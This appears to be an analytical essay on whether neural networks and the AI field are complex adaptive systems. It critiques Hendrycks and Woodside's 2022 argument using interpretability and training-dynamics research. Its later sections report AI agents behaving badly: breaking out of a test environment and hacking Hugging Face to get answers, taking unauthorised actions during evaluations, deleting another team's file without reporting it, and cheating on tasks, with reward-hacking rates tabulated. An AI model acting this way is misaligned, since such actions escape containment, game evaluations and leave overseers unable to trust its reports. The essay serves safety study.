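# Deep Learning and the AI Research Field as Complex Adaptive Systems

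## The 2022 argument and the ideas behind it

In May 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published "Complex Systems for AI Safety", an essay on reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. They argued that neural networks, the companies that run them and the research community that develops them are all complex systems, meaning that their overall behaviour is hard to work out from their parts. They concluded that no single technical fix will make AI safe, so people who want safe AI should work on many things at once, including the incentives inside companies, the number and outlook of researchers, and the field's norms.

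Hendrycks was then in the last year of a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The essay was the third in the two authors' series Pragmatic AI Safety. It was written for people who do or fund AI safety research, and appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum, websites where they discuss strategy. The series began by complaining that AI was advancing much faster than the work on its safety. Some safety researchers did mathematics about hypothetical future systems and had produced few results. Others ran experiments on current systems, but their work was often hard to distinguish from ordinary work on making AI more capable. In the authors' view, neither group paid serious attention to institutions and culture. The authors offered their approach as a complement to the existing ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a companion paper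 by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), followed in June. It argued that AI research lacked any systematic discussion of how to manage rare but extreme risks, and supplied a guide to analysing them.

### Neural networks and how training shapes them

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and another adjustable number b, and applies a fixed function f to the total. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The graph of f has a bend in it; a common choice of f turns every negative total into zero. Without the bend, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and output a probability for each possible next word. The biggest have hundreds of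 billions of weights or more.

Nobody writes these weights by hand. The training procedure starts from random ones, runs the network on an example and computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired output. Calculus then gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The procedure shifts each weight w a little way in the direction that lowers the loss,

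w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size, and goes on to the next batch of examples. For a language model the examples come from an enormous store of text, and the loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the word that in fact came next. Later rounds of training use other signals, such as people's ratings of whole answers.

Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the loss function, and the training procedure sets the weights. No developer can explain what each weight in a large language model is for, as an engineer can for each girder in a bridge. This is a good part of why the comparison with ant colonies and economies appeals to people.

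### What makes a system complex

Most later writers use the definition of a complex system given by Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) wrote that such a system has "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is more than the sum of the parts, but Simon meant only that its properties are hard to infer, even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction, not that it has some mysterious extra ingredient. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly define a complex system as many interacting components that show emergent collective behaviour.

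Emergence is the appearance of system-level properties that the parts lack. A motorway jam, for example, can creep backwards while every car in it moves forwards. A stricter definition also requires a simpler description that predicts how the whole system behaves. Traffic meets this test reasonably well, since engineers can forecast a jam from the density and flow of cars without knowing about individual drivers.

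Traffic also has feedback loops, in which the effects of a change come back to strengthen or weaken it. A city widens a road to relieve congestion, journeys get faster, more people decide to drive, and the road fills up again. This loop cancels the original change, but other loops amplify it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, prices move, and the new prices feed into the next round of predictions.

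In a complex *adaptive* system, the parts or the whole also change in response to their environment and to each other. Drivers adapt when they learn a new route. Turbulent water in a pipe is complex but not adaptive, because its molecules do not learn. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, the computer scientist John Holland (2006) set out four requirements for such a system. Its components, which Holland called agents, act at the same time and send each other signals. What an agent does depends on the signals it receives. Groups of its rules work as reusable building blocks. Finally, the agents change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

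Hendrycks and Woodside wrote "complex system" throughout and listed adaptivity as one of seven hallmarks. The longer term, "complex adaptive system," became prominent in 2023 in an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, in whose lab Hendrycks had done his doctorate. Steinhardt described deep neural networks as complex adaptive systems in which the weights and layers are the components that adapt and evolve together. He applied the term broadly, counting the Earth's climate as an example alongside firms and pathogens. Kolt and colleagues have since used it in law and policy, though they quote Simon's definition, which does not mention adaptation. Hendrycks (2024) kept the shorter term in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* and applied it both to AI systems and to the societies around them.

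The choice of label matters because a network whose weights stay fixed after training easily satisfies Simon's definition, while Holland's is much harder to satisfy.

### Can one still study the parts?

Hendrycks and Woodside took from complexity research the central lesson that reductionism is not enough. If an analyst breaks a system into components, studies each alone and then combines the results, the separation distorts what the analyst sees. They added that even studying the parts in pairs will miss much of the complexity.

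This is right about adding up isolated parts, and Holland agreed, writing that one has to study the interactions as well. But taking a complex system apart can still be useful, and Simon's paper gives a good reason to think so. Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Its rooms have thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into several cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

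For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly or not at all between cubicles in different rooms. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over short periods, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, each room depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

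Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, and systems in which almost everything is strongly linked to almost everything else were rare. Business firms, for example, have departments, and people talk mostly to colleagues in their own. If Simon was right, knowing that a system is complex isn't enough to tell whether one can understand it piece by piece. That depends on whether it has parts that interact only weakly with each other, and whether anyone can find them. These are empirical questions, and the answers for a neural network could easily differ from the answers for a research community.

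### Accident research and a book of maxims

Much of the essay's practical content comes from people who study industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), the best-known book on the subject, that complexity makes failures inevitable in some technologies, and that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident by adding to the complexity. The book came out before Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl, and a 2000 review in *MIT Technology Review* judged that those disasters had borne out Perrow's warnings. The political scientist Todd La Porte was more hopeful. La Porte and colleagues studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and asked how some organisations run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) that traditional models of causation are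 inadequate for accidents in modern systems, where software, people and organisations interact, and proposed a model based on systems theory instead.

Drawing on these writers and others, Hendrycks and Woodside listed fourteen conditions that affect how hazardous a technology is. These include pressure to deliver quickly, competition, the size of the safety team, and safety culture, which is the shared attitudes and habits of an organisation or field towards safety. Their position was closer to La Porte's than to Perrow's, because they wrote that catastrophes are avoidable even though failures are inevitable.

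Their other main source is *The Systems Bible*, a half-humorous book of maxims about how systems go wrong, which the American paediatrician John Gall first published in 1975 under a different title. Hendrycks and Woodside took most of their general lessons about complex systems from it, and said that such lessons can predict the behaviour of AI as well as explain it afterwards. That is a strong claim to base on a book drawn from experience and anecdote. The maxims may still be true, but each needs checking against AI systems.

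### The argument in five premises

Hendrycks and Woodside did not number their steps. Laid out in order, the argument comes to this:

1. **Neural networks are complex systems.** Their functions lie spread over many weights, training organises their insides without a designer's plan, and larger networks show abilities that nobody built in.
2. **The AI research field is a complex system too.** So are the companies that operate AI.
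3. **In such systems, outcomes have many interacting causes, so no single intervention secures safety.** Looking for the one root cause of a catastrophe, or the one component that would prevent it, is a mistake.
4. **Improving contributing factors is therefore a main route to safety.** A contributing factor is a condition that makes an outcome more or less likely without settling it alone. Many of the important ones are also diffuse, which is to say that they work indirectly and across many cases, so that nobody can credit a particular outcome to them.
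5. **Effort should be spread over many of these factors at once.** They interact, and a field that neglects all but the most promising one may find that the neglected ones undo its work.

The support for these premises is uneven. Hendrycks and Woodside listed seven traits to support the claim about networks, but for the claim about the research field they gave only one sentence, which said that all large structures made of people and technology are complex systems. That may be true, but they didn't argue for it. The two claims are also independent. If researchers found a reliable way to work out what each part of a neural network does, the field could still be as complex as before, with companies reacting to competitors and students going where the money is. Networks could also stay opaque while a handful of companies came to dominate the field so thoroughly that one well-chosen rule would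 change its course.

The case for changing incentives and recruiting safety-minded researchers depends mostly on claims about the research field. Steinhardt's 2023 essay was mainly about neural networks and how to train them. For example, it advised developers to begin with high-quality oversight, because a model trained under weak oversight might gradually learn to deceive more capable overseers. That advice could be sound even if the research field were quite simple.

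The step to premise 3 also needs the general claim that complex systems do not yield to single interventions, which the older literature does not fully support. According to Holland, every complex adaptive system that anyone has studied carefully has lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect. A vaccine is such an intervention in the immune system. Holland added that we have no theory of where to look for lever points, and Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that the points of highest leverage are not obvious. This suggests a more cautious version of their case, in which effort should be spread because nobody knows where the lever points are. That is a weaker reason than there being none, and it would no longer apply if somebody found one.

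Holland's advice on organising research is more helpful to the essay. Sixteen years earlier, he recommended that research funders tolerate high failure rates, follow several paths at once and reward the early "stage-setting" work that makes later successes possible. This is close to premises 4 and 5, though he drew it from watching innovative systems and did not test it.

### The view it opposed

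The essay criticized a way of thinking common among its readers. They expected a safety researcher proposing a project to explain exactly how it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A good answer was a short causal story, and projects without one looked like distractions. For example, someone invents a method for detecting deception in AI models, and a leading company adopts it, uses it to catch a dangerous model, and retrains that model before releasing it.

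Hendrycks and Woodside called the question well-intentioned but thought it filtered out too much. Smoking does not guarantee cancer, and a smoker with cancer cannot be sure smoking caused it, yet avoiding cigarettes is plainly a good way to avoid cancer. They thought better institutions and a more safety-conscious research community would work the same way. They also compared the search for one decisive safety mechanism to the belief that computer security is all about firewalls.

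Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged a problem with the smoking example. Doctors know about the effects of smoking because they could compare a great many smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can run a trial on existential catastrophes because no one would be left to observe the results after the first. Hendrycks and Woodside instead relied on factors that have helped repeatedly in similar settings, so their argument depends heavily on how similar those settings are. They also saw a risk in no longer demanding a short explanation of how research serves its purpose. Research only loosely connected to its purpose can drift away from it, particularly when the people doing it never cared much about that purpose. They therefore wanted researchers and funders who do care to keep checking that the work remained relevant.

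## Whether neural networks are complex adaptive systems

A large neural network easily meets Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system. It is less obvious that a network is *adaptive*, or that its complexity has the consequences Hendrycks and Woodside drew from it. Their essay supported the claim about networks with four hallmarks, each covered in about one line: functions spread redundantly over many parts, many weak nonlinear connections, self-organisation, and adaptivity. Researchers have since learned enough about the insides of networks to check all four.

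### Checking the four hallmarks

A distributed and redundant function doesn't depend on any single part, so it survives the loss of one. Steinhardt's 2023 essay cites an experiment by Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it correctly continues with "Mary". They traced the answer to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When they switched those heads off, the model lost surprisingly little of its ability, because other heads that had contributed almost nothing before took over copying the name.

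For several years many researchers held the stronger view that networks jumble unrelated functions together. For example, one neuron (another word for a unit) in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected this view. Its author, Cammarata, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the example that introduced superposition. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron whose output can be positive or negative has two poles.) About 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable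 by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and Cammarata offers his account as a working hypothesis.

A neuron can have only one function even if each function needs many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarises related work from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic that found this combination. Neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once, and the models held facts in a distributed form that the researchers could still interpret. So the first hallmark holds, but it gives less reason than people thought in 2022 to expect the parts to be impossible to interpret.

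The second hallmark is partly true by construction, since every unit applies a nonlinear function. If the network also depends on numerous weak connections, removing them should ruin its performance. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin removed the smallest weights from image classifiers and found that the remaining network, often less than a fifth of the original, could learn the task just as well from the same starting values. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), reports a newer measurement by Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Different neurons are weak on different words, so most neurons are not useless, but few matter much for any one word.

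This is the weakest of the four hallmarks, but the essay's argument is nearly as strong without it, because sparsely connected systems can also be complex. In an economy, for example, most people never trade with one another.

Self-organisation means that order arises from the interactions of the parts and not from a plan or a central controller. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. No developer planned that. The arithmetic of training is also surprisingly local. For the weight on a connection from unit i to unit j, the gradient is

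∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = aᵢδⱼ,

where aᵢ is the signal that unit i sends forward and δⱼ is an error signal that comes back through unit j. Each weight changes according to two numbers found at its own ends. But δⱼ itself comes from the loss, a single measure that the developers chose. A network therefore organises itself in the sense that nobody designs its contents, while a very definite outside target drives the process. An ant colony has nothing quite like that.

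Hendrycks and Woodside mentioned few-shot models and online models as examples of adaptivity. An online model keeps changing its weights while people use it, which is adaptive by any definition. A few-shot model keeps its weights fixed and adapts to examples in the text it receives. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the model got about 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples, and all of them right with several worked examples before the question. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so the improvement lasted only while they were in the text.

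### In training, finished and in use

Whether a few-shot model counts as adaptive depends largely on how one defines the system. A network during training, a trained network with fixed weights, and a deployed model together with its users do not all have the same hallmarks of a complex adaptive system.

| Hallmark | Network in training | Finished network, weights fixed | Deployed model with its users |
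|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed functions | Develop as training goes on | Yes | Yes |
| Many nonlinear interactions | Yes | Yes, though few matter at a time | Yes |
| Self-organisation | Yes, under a loss that developers choose | No, it keeps the structure that training left | Partly, as habits and prompts spread without a plan |
| Adaptivity | Yes, the weights change at every step | Only within the text it is reading | Yes, users and developers respond to the model and to each other |

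Once trained, a neural network is complex but hardly adaptive. Given the same text and the same random numbers for choosing words, it produces the same answer every time. By Holland's standard, it is therefore a complex system like turbulent water rather than a complex adaptive system. A network in training comes much closer to meeting that standard, because its units signal to each other and its weights change in ways that improve performance.

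Warnings that complex systems adapt to interventions apply to training and to a model's deployment among users, but much less to frozen weights that a researcher is examining.

### Training as a dynamical system

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) worked out in some detail what makes training complex. They wanted to explain why developers do not understand how a network learns, even though they have complete access to the training process.

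Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states with a rule that leads from each state to the next. The state is the network's weights, the rule is the update formula, and the training data are the environment. A network with only two weights would trace a path across a map on which the height of the ground is the loss, and each update would be a step downhill. A real network does the same in billions of dimensions. They then look for features associated with complex dynamics, beginning with sensitivity to the starting point.

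A ball on the ridge of a gable roof rolls left or right depending on a tiny difference in where someone puts it down. The logistic map, a formula that biologists use to relate the size of a population to its size a generation earlier, shows the same thing in numbers. One version is

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Two runs that start from 0.51 and 0.52 reach about 0.0016 and 0.0064 after two steps. After ten steps, they are at 0.530 and 0.996.

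Stein and Raidl do not say that every small change to a network's starting weights has such effects. They think the distribution from which developers draw the random starting weights matters more. Some units use a function that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The hyperbolic tangent, a common choice, has a slope of 1 at zero and about 0.01 at three. If the starting weights are so large that many units begin on the flat part, the weights feeding those units barely change during training. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment from 2010 in which the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. In another, by Kaiming He and colleagues in 2015, a network learned with one distribution but not with another that differed in a single parameter.

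In that last case, training depended heavily on the starting point, but a page of algebra was enough to predict how. The network had 30 layers, and with the initialization that failed, each layer roughly halved the variance of the signal passing through it, leaving about a billionth of the variance at the end. Kaiming He and colleagues had worked this out on paper and chose their distribution of initial weights to cancel the effect.

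The next feature is feedback. Stein and Raidl give the example of predators and prey, where successful hunts leave fewer prey and so make later hunts less successful. In a network, each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights, so each update changes the gradient for the next update of all the other weights.

Even a network with two weights shows this. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The input and desired output are both 1, and the loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Training pushes w₁ in proportion to (1 − w₁w₂)w₂, and w₂ in proportion to (1 − w₁w₂)w₁. If w₁ starts at 0.1 and w₂ at 1, the pushes are 0.9 and 0.09. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move to 0.55 and 1.045. The error, 1 − w₁w₂, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.43, but the push on w₂ has risen from 0.09 to 0.23 because w₁ has grown.

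Nobody has found a tractable formula that describes in fine detail the whole training path of a network with billions of weights. Stein and Raidl point out that researchers who study natural systems with feedback often have to rely on computer simulations, which may misrepresent the system. Machine-learning researchers don't have this problem because they can run the actual network. Without a formula, though, they have to generalise from experiments. Stein and Raidl cite work that finds many of these experiments poor, because researchers set them up in ways that favour the result they hope for and because important concepts lack clear definitions.

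Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. They started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to more varied shapes. The timing of the switch affected how well the network did on new images. In 2017, Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for people to notice, which changed the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

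Both results are somewhat weaker than they look. Koh and Liang calculated their alteration to do damage, so we can learn little from it about what an accidental speck on a photograph would do. And order matters even in very simple systems. For example, a number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each target in turn ends at 1.75 if the targets are 1 and then 3, but at 1.25 if they are 3 and then 1.

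Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity of machine learning may be irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn. They suspect that making networks less opaque "might be a pipe dream", except by building interpretable ones from the start. Their evidence arguably doesn't support going this far. Their examples show that even experts often cannot foresee the result of a training run, but it may still be possible to explain the result afterwards. Stein and Raidl themselves see promise in coarse-graining, describing a system by a few broad quantities and ignoring the fine detail.

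### Neurons are not agents

The most obvious objection to comparing neural networks with ant colonies and economies is that a network's units only add up numbers and apply a fixed function, while ants follow scents and firms pursue profits. Holland's agents change in ways that usually improve their own performance, but a weight has no performance of its own and changes in ways that improve the network's performance.

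The difference matters because many of the best-known control problems arise when a system's parts have their own goals. Drivers fill a widened road because they want to get to work sooner, and some firms move abroad to avoid a government's cap on pollution. If no part of the system has its own goals, it is less clear why an intervention should backfire.

Steinhardt anticipated the objection in 2023 and gave two replies. The first was that agency might appear at a level between the single neuron and the whole network. A subnetwork of many neurons could come to pursue a goal and preserve itself. Steinhardt compared this with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of a person's brain produces both a compulsion and reasons for giving in to it, and the person may resist treatment. The comparison shows that such a subnetwork is conceivable in a network of simple units, but it isn't evidence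 that artificial networks contain one. Steinhardt agreed that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in them.

His second reply was that a deployed model belongs to a larger system that does contain agents. Users search for prompts that make a chatbot do something new, and they get around safeguards. If writing assistants make one style of prose easiest to produce, that style could come to dominate, and people used to it will resist a change. This is a convincing reason to study models together with their users, but it would apply equally to a search engine whose rules engineers had written by hand, so we learn little from it about neural networks in particular.

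Another difference, which Steinhardt did not discuss, is that at any given moment in ordinary training, every weight moves to reduce the same loss. Departments in a company can work against each other because each has its own budget and bonuses, but groups of weights have no such separate incentives. We should therefore be a little suspicious of analogies with office politics.

On the other hand, developers train a language model in stages with different losses, and later stages build on earlier ones. Shone and Dunlap found that further training of a finished model reuses functions its neurons already had. They also tested methods of "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So a network can fail to change in the way its developers intended even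 though none of its parts is an agent. This supports Steinhardt's general worry better than the comparison with compulsions does.

### Simple laws for large networks

A reader commenting under Hendrycks and Woodside's essay soon objected to its lesson that reductionism is not enough. The commenter said they had assumed reduction must be linear, as if an analyst could only study parts in isolation and then add them up. Epidemiologists, by contrast, divide a population into groups such as the healthy and the infected, write down how fast people move between them, and repeat the calculation for each day. New infections depend on the number of healthy people multiplied by the number of infected ones, so the model is nonlinear, but it still consists of parts and their interactions. The commenter admitted that such methods may give only statistical answers, but thought that certainty was never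 available outside pure mathematics and logic.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) have since made a much fuller case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. (The first author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon.) They point out that nothing about training is hidden. An economist has to guess at the equations that govern a market, whereas a machine-learning researcher knows the update rule and can record every weight at every step. The obstacle, in their words, is "not opacity, but complexity", and they think the complexity conceals regularities that a theory can describe. They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*. It would mostly predict broad quantities, as the physics of gases does without tracking each particle.

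They collect five kinds of evidence that such a theory is on its way. Theorists can solve some simple networks completely, and can simplify others by treating them as infinitely wide or deep. Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as the loss. Researchers are learning to separate the effects of settings such as the step size, and the same behaviour recurs in different networks.

The two-weight network above is of the solvable kind. One can calculate where training ends without running it, even though there is feedback between the weights at every step. If the steps are small enough, w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training. It starts at 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, and training ends when w₁w₂ = 1, so the weights must finish near 0.79 and 1.27.

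In a valley with the loss L = ½cw², where c measures how sharply the valley curves, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size. If c is below 2/η, w shrinks towards the bottom. If c is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 then multiplies w by −0.5 at each step, and a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature that real networks meet during plain gradient descent. It typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the longer run.

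Stein and Raidl list this phenomenon, the "edge of stability", among the surprises that researchers have struggled to explain, while Simon and colleagues list it among the simple laws. Both descriptions are fair, because it surprised people and is also a regularity that holds across networks with enormous numbers of interacting weights.

Simon and colleagues also mention that developers can tune some settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. This wouldn't work if training were as sensitive to small changes as the logistic map in every respect. I think their argument against ruling out reduction in general succeeds, or nearly does, but it has a limit that matters for safety.

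Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe aggregates, and to predict average-case behaviour more than to provide worst-case guarantees. People worried about catastrophe usually want to know about rare and specific behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its overseers, and they can't learn that from even a very precise prediction of the model's loss.

### Taking a network apart

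To learn about specific behaviour, researchers have to look inside particular networks. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what the components of a trained network do and how they combine. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

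The neuron studies of late 2026 give this programme some of its best support. Cammarata retrained an old image model, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its design but no change in its size or training data. Researchers who first studied the model could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but 99–100% of them were easy to interpret in the retrained version. Shone and Dunlap used neurons in language models to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the same neurons worked about as well as methods that need their own training.

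Such practical tests are worth more than a convincing description of what a neuron does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because of faulty statistics, the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

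Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main focus and turned to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The Anthropic team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

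This change gives some support to Hendrycks and Woodside's view. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Anthropic had pursued one for years with money, talent and full access to its own models. But most of the reasons given for the change are about urgency. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and these incidents need investigating. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers learn less from reading it. The team could accept all this and still believe that full decomposition would eventually work. Its new work also includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which Hendrycks and Woodside thought unproductive in complex systems.

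*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) suggests what a different level of abstraction might look like. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in writing, and a second copy to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description carried more information. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

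This summarises the joint activity of many neurons without explaining how each one contributed, much as Herbert Simon's single thermometer per room gives one temperature without measuring every cubicle. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

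## What systems theory predicts about AI models, and what has been observed

Besides looking inside a network, Hendrycks and Woodside proposed working out what it might do from general lessons about systems of every kind, such as the maxims in Gall's *The Systems Bible*. Gall wrote in 1975, mostly about human organisations, so he could not have fitted his maxims to language models, which makes such models a fair test. However, Hendrycks and Woodside chose and interpreted the maxims in 2022, when people already knew about some of the behaviour the maxims were meant to predict, such as GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic two years earlier.

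A prediction also has to rule something out. The table lists five of the maxims, what Hendrycks and Woodside took each to mean for AI, and a result that would count against it. They did not name any such results, so the last column is an attempt to supply them.

| Maxim | Meaning for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems develop goals of their own | Models may seek power or try to preserve themselves | Models that pursue only the goals people give them, even in unfamiliar situations |
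| Goals inside the system come before the stated goal | A trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its developers wrote down | Models that do the task properly even when a shortcut would score as well |
| A system's structure does not show how it will fail | People will find most failures through testing, not by thinking about the design | Failures that someone works out from the design before seeing them |
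| An enlarged system behaves differently from the small one | Larger models will have abilities that smaller ones lack, perhaps including deception | Abilities that simply continue the trend from smaller models |
| Complex systems that work grow out of simple ones that work | Developers should make today's models safe and scale them up carefully | A safe advanced model whose simpler predecessors were unsafe |

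### Goals of their own

The first maxim is hard to test because people use the word "goal" loosely. If every stable pattern counts as a goal, no system could contradict the maxim. Steinhardt, who also drew on Gall, gave an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. When cases fell, people became less careful and cases rose again, so for a while society seemed to have the "goal" of keeping the reproduction number (how many others each infected person infects) close to one. Nobody wanted this outcome, which came from a feedback loop. By the same standard, a heater with a thermostat has a goal.

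A more demanding version would be that, across many tasks, a model pursues a goal nobody gave it and does the task somewhat worse as a result. Hendrycks and Woodside seem to have meant this, since their example was self-preservation and power-seeking.

Some events of 2026 look like this at first. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents (models that act as well as answer, for example by running programs) took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

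The agents broke the rules to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. This is alarming, but it's poor evidence that the agents had a goal of their own. It fits Gall's next maxim better.

### Scores instead of tasks

According to Gall's second maxim, when an organisation divides up its work, each department pursues its own part of the overall purpose and may gain enough power to pull the whole organisation towards that part. Hendrycks and Woodside saw the same pattern in *mesa-optimisation*, the AI safety term for training that produces a model with its own objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. They said systems theorists had been predicting this in general terms for decades.

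The best numbers come from tests of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security firm Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

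| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models cheated at least occasionally, as the maxim suggests. But the maxim doesn't predict that one model would cheat at a rate of 0.8% and another at 62.8%. For anyone choosing or training a model, that difference matters more than the fact that they all cheated.

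The results also provide less evidence about goals inside a model than the comparison with departments implies. A department that captures a company has interests of its own, but reward hacking can occur without any part of the model having such interests. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, including tricks that fool the scorer. The cheating rates therefore support the weaker reading of the maxim, that the objective a system pursues can differ from the one people intend, but they do not show a subsystem taking over.

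Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Under the harshest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more in response to the prompt. The cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

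That shift resembles firms moving abroad to avoid a cap on pollution, and it is closer to what a systems theorist would expect than the cheating rates alone are. But Kouremetis's instructions explicitly banned searching the internet for the solution, so they may simply have suppressed searches better than they suppressed other tricks.

### Failures that testing finds

Gall's third maxim is that a complex system's structure doesn't ordinarily reveal how it will fail. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded from this that nobody will make AI safe by reasoning about a design until it has no flaws.

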